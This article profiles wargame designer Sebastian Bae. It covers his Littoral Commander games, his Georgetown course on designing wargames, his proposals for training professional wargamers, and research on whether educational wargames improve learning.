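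The second full game in the series, Littoral Commander: The Baltic, came out in 2025. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 25-13 ~ Unboxing Littoral Commander* (2025) credits Bae as lead designer and Nick Wernert as co-designer. The game covers a hypothetical Russian invasion of the Baltic region around 2030 and has 277 cards and 11 scenarios. In one scenario, Russia tries to seize the Swedish island of Gotland, and in another, American forces evacuate civilians while Russia tries to disrupt the evacuation. Bae also planned expansions with NATO and Japanese forces.

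### Wargames for the lower ranks

Bae compares military wargaming to golf, a pastime of the wealthy, who in this case are senior leaders. He says the games tend to stay in major headquarters, where they often serve one command's view of a problem. He wants sergeants to play with corporals and junior Marines, and imagines them arguing about the future of the Corps over beer and chips in the barracks.

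The aim comes from his own enlisted service. The Cove reports that he joined in 2007 as a reserve infantryman, a detail his standard biographies leave out. He told Grant that he had deployed with Echo Company of 2/23, a reserve battalion, which supports this account. If he served six years from 2007, he left in about 2013. Reservists can attend university between periods of duty, so his time at Berkeley may have overlapped with his service, although he remembers going there afterwards. An overlap would make the early dates in his career much easier to reconcile.

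In the 2023 essay, Bae argues that ordinary exercises give junior leaders little practice in making decisions. Commanders have good reason to script exercises to test equipment and rehearse skills, but scripting leaves little room for an opponent to act unexpectedly. In a wargame, a sergeant can make a bad decision, see the consequences and try again.

Military schools have been adding wargames, but these reach only a minority of officers. Bae and Kearney similarly complain that most educational wargaming takes place in classrooms far from frontline units. Outside the schools, Bae writes, it usually depends on one enthusiast and a tolerant commander. He has seen many units build a wargaming programme and then lose it when the commander changes.

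In the 1980s, the Marine Corps introduced an earlier family of wargames, TACWAR, with four games for different levels of command. It gave units staff, facilities and money to run them. By the late 1990s, extra rules had made TACWAR too laborious to play, and much of the support had disappeared.

The Marine Corps Association's *Make it Stick* describes a similar gap between policy and practice. A Marine Corps order still calls for "daily" decision-making exercises, but according to the article, probably few Marines do them that often. Commercial wargames are also hard to install on government computers, the article says.

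Bae proposes five changes:

- an annual fund for educational games, so they do not have to compete with analytical ones for money
- wider distribution of games that already work well in military schools
- permanent wargaming staff, who would remain when officers moved on
- training for enlisted leaders in how to use and teach wargames
- a mix of board games and newer technology

Bae acknowledges his interest as a designer and teacher, and says he is not arguing for his own game alone. But he bases his account of programmes collapsing on what he has seen, and does not say how many units started programmes or how long those programmes lasted. Those figures would show whether permanent staff were the best use of the money or whether units mainly lacked time.

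Time is a serious obstacle for a game like Littoral Commander, since an advanced scenario can take four hours. In the Army Mad Scientist interview, Bae suggested adding 20-minute games on subjects such as evacuating casualties, distributing water or maintaining equipment. These would suit junior soldiers whose jobs have little to do with missiles, and would prepare more of them for longer games.

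## Teaching at Georgetown and the case for wargaming education

The short games that Bae wants for junior soldiers need designers, and few people design wargames for a living. He trains some designers himself as an adjunct at Georgetown's Center for Security Studies, which runs the university's Security Studies Program. He teaches an elective there called Basics of Wargaming. In his writing since 2018, he has argued that the profession needs many more ways for people to enter it.

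### The Georgetown course

The course began in 2019. In a December 2020 essay for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Bae wrote that he had first tried out his teaching in 2018, holding two Sunday seminars a semester. Students from those seminars made up the first class.

Most students arrive with little experience of hobby or professional wargames, so Bae starts with simple ones. He thinks novices who start with a complicated game are likely to lose interest. Friedrich, a game about the Seven Years' War, has rules that he says fit on a playing card, but players still have to manage supplies and decide which risks to take. The early games also introduce common mechanics, such as using cards to settle combat, which students can borrow for their own designs.

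Small teams then research, design and test an original educational game on a subject related to military strategy. Students also consider what makes a wargame good or bad and the weaknesses of wargaming as a method, according to the Georgetown University Wargaming Society's course description, *SEST 560*.

Bae told Wild Blue Yonder in 2022 that his classes have roughly 12 to 18 students. About a quarter want to continue with wargaming, and one or two take jobs in game design. He is content with that, because the others leave with a better understanding of games.

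The Georgetown University Wargaming Society's gallery of student work, *SEST 560 Basics of Wargaming*, lists 26 games from 2019 to 2025 and credits 77 designers. That averages 11 designers a year, slightly below the range Bae gave, though the gallery may omit some students. If one or two from each class found design jobs, the course has produced between 7 and 14 professional designers in seven years. This estimate is rough because Bae gave his figures in conversation, before the latest classes.

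The course has also moved closer to professional work. The gallery lists no sponsor for the six games from 2019 and 2020, but it lists one for each of the nine from 2024 and 2025. The sponsors include US Space Command, the Colombian Navy and the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Three students designed Pacific Wind for the Office of the Secretary of the Navy. Its players balance evacuating American and Japanese citizens against fighting to defend Taiwan. Working for a sponsor gives students some practice in handling clients, one of the skills Bae says new designers lack.

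### Thor's Hammer

In 2021, Jonathan Abshire, Jamie Hood and Zack Watson designed Thor's Hammer for the US Army Command and General Staff College. The game covers a future conflict with Russia in Norway and is meant to teach officers how difficult it is to supply ground units during large-scale combat in a place with few resources.

The final exam was a playtest, and Reed describes it from a guest's point of view in *A Night with Georgetown University Wargaming*. Bae invited commercial designers and wargamers from RAND, CNA and the Center for Army Analysis, and assigned each to one of four student games. The students taught the rules, ran the game and listened to comments. They had submitted design journals and draft rules during the semester.

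Reed, a Defense Department wargamer who used to work in logistics, played Thor's Hammer and thought even a novice could see from it how supply affects combat. The students still had revisions to make before the college received the game in 2022. A photograph in one of Bae's later presentations shows Army officers playing it, so it reached its intended audience, but neither Bae nor Reed reports what the officers learned.

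Another game tested that evening, Competition: AI, covered the contest between the United States and China over military AI during the following ten years. Its designers wanted players to see why long-term investment matters and how much armed forces depend on commercial companies.

### The society and the other courses

Bae is the faculty adviser to the Georgetown University Wargaming Society, which started in January 2020 with no games. By November, publishers, designers and hobbyists had donated more than 130.

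The pandemic closed the campus soon after the society began. Members moved their game nights online and turned a monthly series of guest talks into weekly webinars, which made the society known among professional wargamers across the country. The Georgetown University Wargaming Society says most of its events are free and open to the public. It also recruits outside players to test games from Bae's course. In November 2024 it hosted a two-day wargaming conference with Army Mad Scientist.

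While at RAND, Bae also helped set up game design courses at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College and the US Naval Academy. A RAND research centre funded the Marine course, which he taught with two of the college's professors. He planned to share the Marines' games with operational units and to use the midshipmen's games in other Naval Academy classes.

Biographies from his time at CNA describe both courses in the past tense. Wargaming has continued at the Naval Academy, though. CIMSEC reports that the academy has a wargaming club, uses wargame scenarios in history classes and has added wargames to a new course on maritime warfare.

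### A profession with few ways in

In his 2018 essay, Bae described military wargaming as an inverted pyramid. The people who had led the field in the 1980s and 1990s greatly outnumbered their younger colleagues, and nobody had a system for replacing them. Besides an online library of games, he proposed:

- tournaments at military schools, with commendations or ceremonial swords as prizes
- authority for wargaming centres to screen candidates for their posts and exchange staff for a year
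- wargaming courses run jointly by military and civilian universities, on the model of Hacking for Defense, a programme in which students work on real Pentagon problems
- one-day unclassified games for university students, which he called Minerva Wargames

Tournaments and one-day games would attract people to wargaming, and courses would train them. The new posts would let service members use that training, but civilians would still need to find employers.

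Bae returned to the problem when he led a working group at the 2021 Connections conference, an annual meeting of professional wargamers. The group's work led to *Forging Wargamers*, a book of nine chapters by different authors, on subjects ranging from the training of future officers to the education of people who commission wargames. Bae (2022) wrote in the book that the discipline had "no established pathway from novice to master".

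A survey in Natalia Wojtowicz's chapter supports Bae. She found only 24 people at the 2021 conference who worked full-time on wargaming and had it in their job description. Most respondents had learned wargaming through self-study or on the job. About 450 people attended but few answered the survey, so 24 is a minimum for the conference and weak evidence of the profession's overall size.

But only a quarter of the survey's respondents said that knowing more about wargaming could get them promoted, and Wojtowicz concluded that better education would not automatically create more opportunities. Unless employers create junior posts, more courses will mainly produce more applicants for the same few jobs.

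In the book's conclusion, Bae asks how civilians can get the experience they need for a wargaming job when people learn wargaming on the job. He also quotes Caitlyn Leong, a student in his first class and later president of the Georgetown society, who complained that student groups had little contact with professionals. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Wargame Cookbook* describes her as an experienced cyber threat analyst.

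Bae admits that the book is mostly Anglo-American, male and focused on the Defense Department. He told Wild Blue Yonder that he also regretted having no chapter by a commander or teacher using wargames for the first time. This gap is significant because newcomers could tell hesitant colleagues what went wrong and whether the effort was worthwhile.

He took the argument further in *Approaching the Wargaming Event Horizon*, a set of slides from 2023 or later for Connections UK, the British version of the conference. Under the heading "Too Old, Too Busy", he says that senior professionals rarely have time to contribute beyond their jobs. Beginners also have few professional rulebooks or game reports to study. He therefore wants more unclassified educational games that beginners can copy and learn from, as well as internships, formal mentoring and succession plans.

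### Why Marine Corps programmes lapsed

Trained designers would not be enough if military units stopped using their games. Bae and Brown (2021), in *Promise Unfulfilled*, found that the Marine Corps had repeatedly taken up educational wargaming and then let it decline. Ian Brown was a Marine major who later worked with Bae on *Forging Wargamers*.

Many of the games became too complicated. In the 1960s, players of the Landing Force War Game needed about six months to simulate 24 hours of combat. TACWAR, which was meant to be easier, also became too complicated. Bae and Brown blame a belief that a more complex game must be more realistic.

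Wargaming programmes also depended on individuals. In 1997 General Charles Krulak, the head of the Marine Corps, ordered commanders at every level to train their subordinates with wargames. That year Marines could download Marine Doom, a military version of the video game Doom II, for free. But Krulak's order had no mechanism to enforce it after he left, and after 2001 the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq took up the Corps's attention. Wargaming revived at some schools from about 2015, and spread faster after General Berger called for it throughout Marine training and education in 2019.

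Bae and Brown recommend using a range of simple games, playing them repeatedly and connecting the separate programmes. They say cost is a poor excuse because most commercial games sell for less than $100. They also advise leaders to rely on enthusiastic Marines rather than wait for formal funding or staff. This gets a programme started quickly but leaves it vulnerable when those Marines move on. The permanent wargaming staff that Bae proposed in 2023 would solve that problem better.

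### Which proposals have taken hold

Tournaments have spread since 2018. The Krulak Center runs an annual tournament for the schools of Marine Corps University, and the Army's staff college held its first Battle for Moscow Tournament in 2021, according to the Georgetown University Wargaming Society's *GUWS Gaming*. The Commandant's Cup now also includes players from allied forces.

The Krulak Center has also built a library of computer and board games for the university's students, though it is much smaller than the Defense Department-wide online library Bae had in mind. His own course comes close to the Hacking for Defense model, since students now design games for military sponsors.

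There has been less progress on specialist posts. The College of Enlisted Military Education had recently hired wargame specialists and designers when Bae spoke to Wild Blue Yonder in 2022. But in *Forging Wargamers* that year, he wrote that uniformed wargaming posts were often subject to the "capricious whims" of the services. The screening he had proposed was therefore probably still not normal practice.

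It is hard to know how much Bae influenced these changes. Marine Corps University had tried tournaments before his 2018 essay, and Berger's orders gave its schools a stronger reason to expand them.

### Evidence that educational wargames work

Bae believes wargames are good teaching tools, but he told Wild Blue Yonder that their formal evaluation was "sadly understudied". Advocates usually rely on history. They often cite Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War and said the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise.

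Bae and Brown quote Nimitz and describe how a Marine lieutenant used the board game Advanced Squad Leader on the eve of the 1991 Gulf War to rehearse an attack on a triangular Iraqi position. Most players attacked its broad side with a whole company and failed. One captain succeeded by sending his platoons forward in turn, protected by mortars and smoke. During the war, the Marines mostly sent whole regiments with tank support against such positions, but Bae and Brown say the rehearsed tactics proved invaluable in the few places where infantry took the positions.

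In the 2022 interview, Bae said he distrusts this kind of evidence because advocates can choose the stories that suit them, and an officer who credits wargames with his success may have forgotten a professor or another course that helped him just as much. He wanted military schools to survey students throughout their education, and praised the work of Kuehn, who directs assessment at Marine Corps University. In *Sebastian Bae on Gaming*, an Information Professionals Association podcast about games and national security, he suggested that students research how to measure what people learn from games.

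Rosen and Kerr, two researchers at the Naval War College, have since provided better evidence in *Wargaming Preferences* (2024). They studied War at Sea, a game in which teams plan and fight campaigns such as the 1944 Battle of Leyte Gulf, and surveyed 35 students whose seminars played it and 63 whose seminars did not. The share of players who ranked activities like wargames among their three preferred ways to learn rose from 40 to 77 per cent. It changed little in the other group, although only 27 of those 63 answered the second survey.

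Liking a teaching method does not prove that it works. Rosen and Kerr cite a study of a Harvard physics class in which students thought they had learned less from active lessons but had learned more. In earlier work on War at Sea, however, they tested students on Leyte Gulf. Players did better than before the game, and better than students who had not played.

This is stronger evidence than an admiral's memories, but instructors chose whether to use the game, so the two groups may have had different kinds of teachers. The game also added about six hours to the usual case study, so players may have learned more simply because they spent longer on the battle. A fairer comparison would give the other seminars six extra hours of reading and discussion on the same subject.

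*Educational Wargaming in Higher Education* (Bennerstedt and Sjöblom, 2026) reviewed 15 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Many of them reported benefits such as greater engagement and better decision-making, but their researchers often measured learning in limited or inconsistent ways. The review also found a lack of the long-term research that Bae had asked for. Wargames probably help students learn course material, but there is much less evidence that officers who play them make better decisions years later.

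### What a debrief adds

Bae considers the debrief, the discussion after play, as important as the game itself. His story of the two Marines, one of whom held their aircraft carriers back while the other moved theirs in, shows why. They were playing Assassin's Mace, a Marine Corps game about war in the Pacific, with some of his Georgetown students. Their lecture slides had shown the reach of Chinese ballistic missiles as rings on a map.

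The Marine who held back thought the rings meant the missiles would destroy any ship inside them. He missed much of the fighting and lost his carriers anyway. The other had decided he could do nothing useful from so far away.

The class might have concluded from the result alone that commanders should be aggressive. In the debrief, they learned how each Marine had interpreted the slides. A range ring shows how far a missile can fly, but not how likely it is to find and hit a moving ship. A teacher who hears the first Marine's explanation can correct that misunderstanding, improve the lecture and ask the class when it would be wiser to wait.

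Players do not always make good use of the discussion. Alme and Hvidsten (2022), drawing on interviews and their own wargames, warn that players may learn less if they fail to switch from experiencing the game to reflecting on it. Rosen and Kerr's students ranked the debrief as less useful than playing or preparing. Rosen and Kerr suggest that the students may have misjudged how they learned, or that researchers may overrate debriefs for experienced officers. Comparing groups that play the same game with and without a debrief would help show which explanation is right.

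### Finding time in the syllabus

Some teachers object that a wargame takes time from other material, which Bae's interviewer at Air University called the "tyranny of content". Bae replied that teachers change their courses all the time, and that many had surely made room for the war in Ukraine that year. He thinks the objection is often an excuse from teachers who do not know how to run a game, and that experienced colleagues can help them.

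He also pointed out that games can be short. Bombdiggity, for example, takes about 20 minutes and could replace part of a seminar or a few lecture slides. He does not want games to take over the course, partly because forceful players can push others aside. He admitted he had no solution for teachers whose superiors dictate the syllabus.

Frequent changes to a syllabus do not make a game better than the material it replaces. Bae's point about short games is more persuasive, because a class loses little if one goes badly. Teachers still have to prepare. A writer in War Room (2026) recommends keeping games simple and making sure that teachers know them well, so that dice rolls do not distract the class from the lesson.

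The Naval War College results may not apply to 20-minute games, since War at Sea takes much longer. Its players strongly disagreed that they would rather have spent the time on other content, rating the statement 1.5 out of 5 on average. But they could not know how much they would have learned from that other content.
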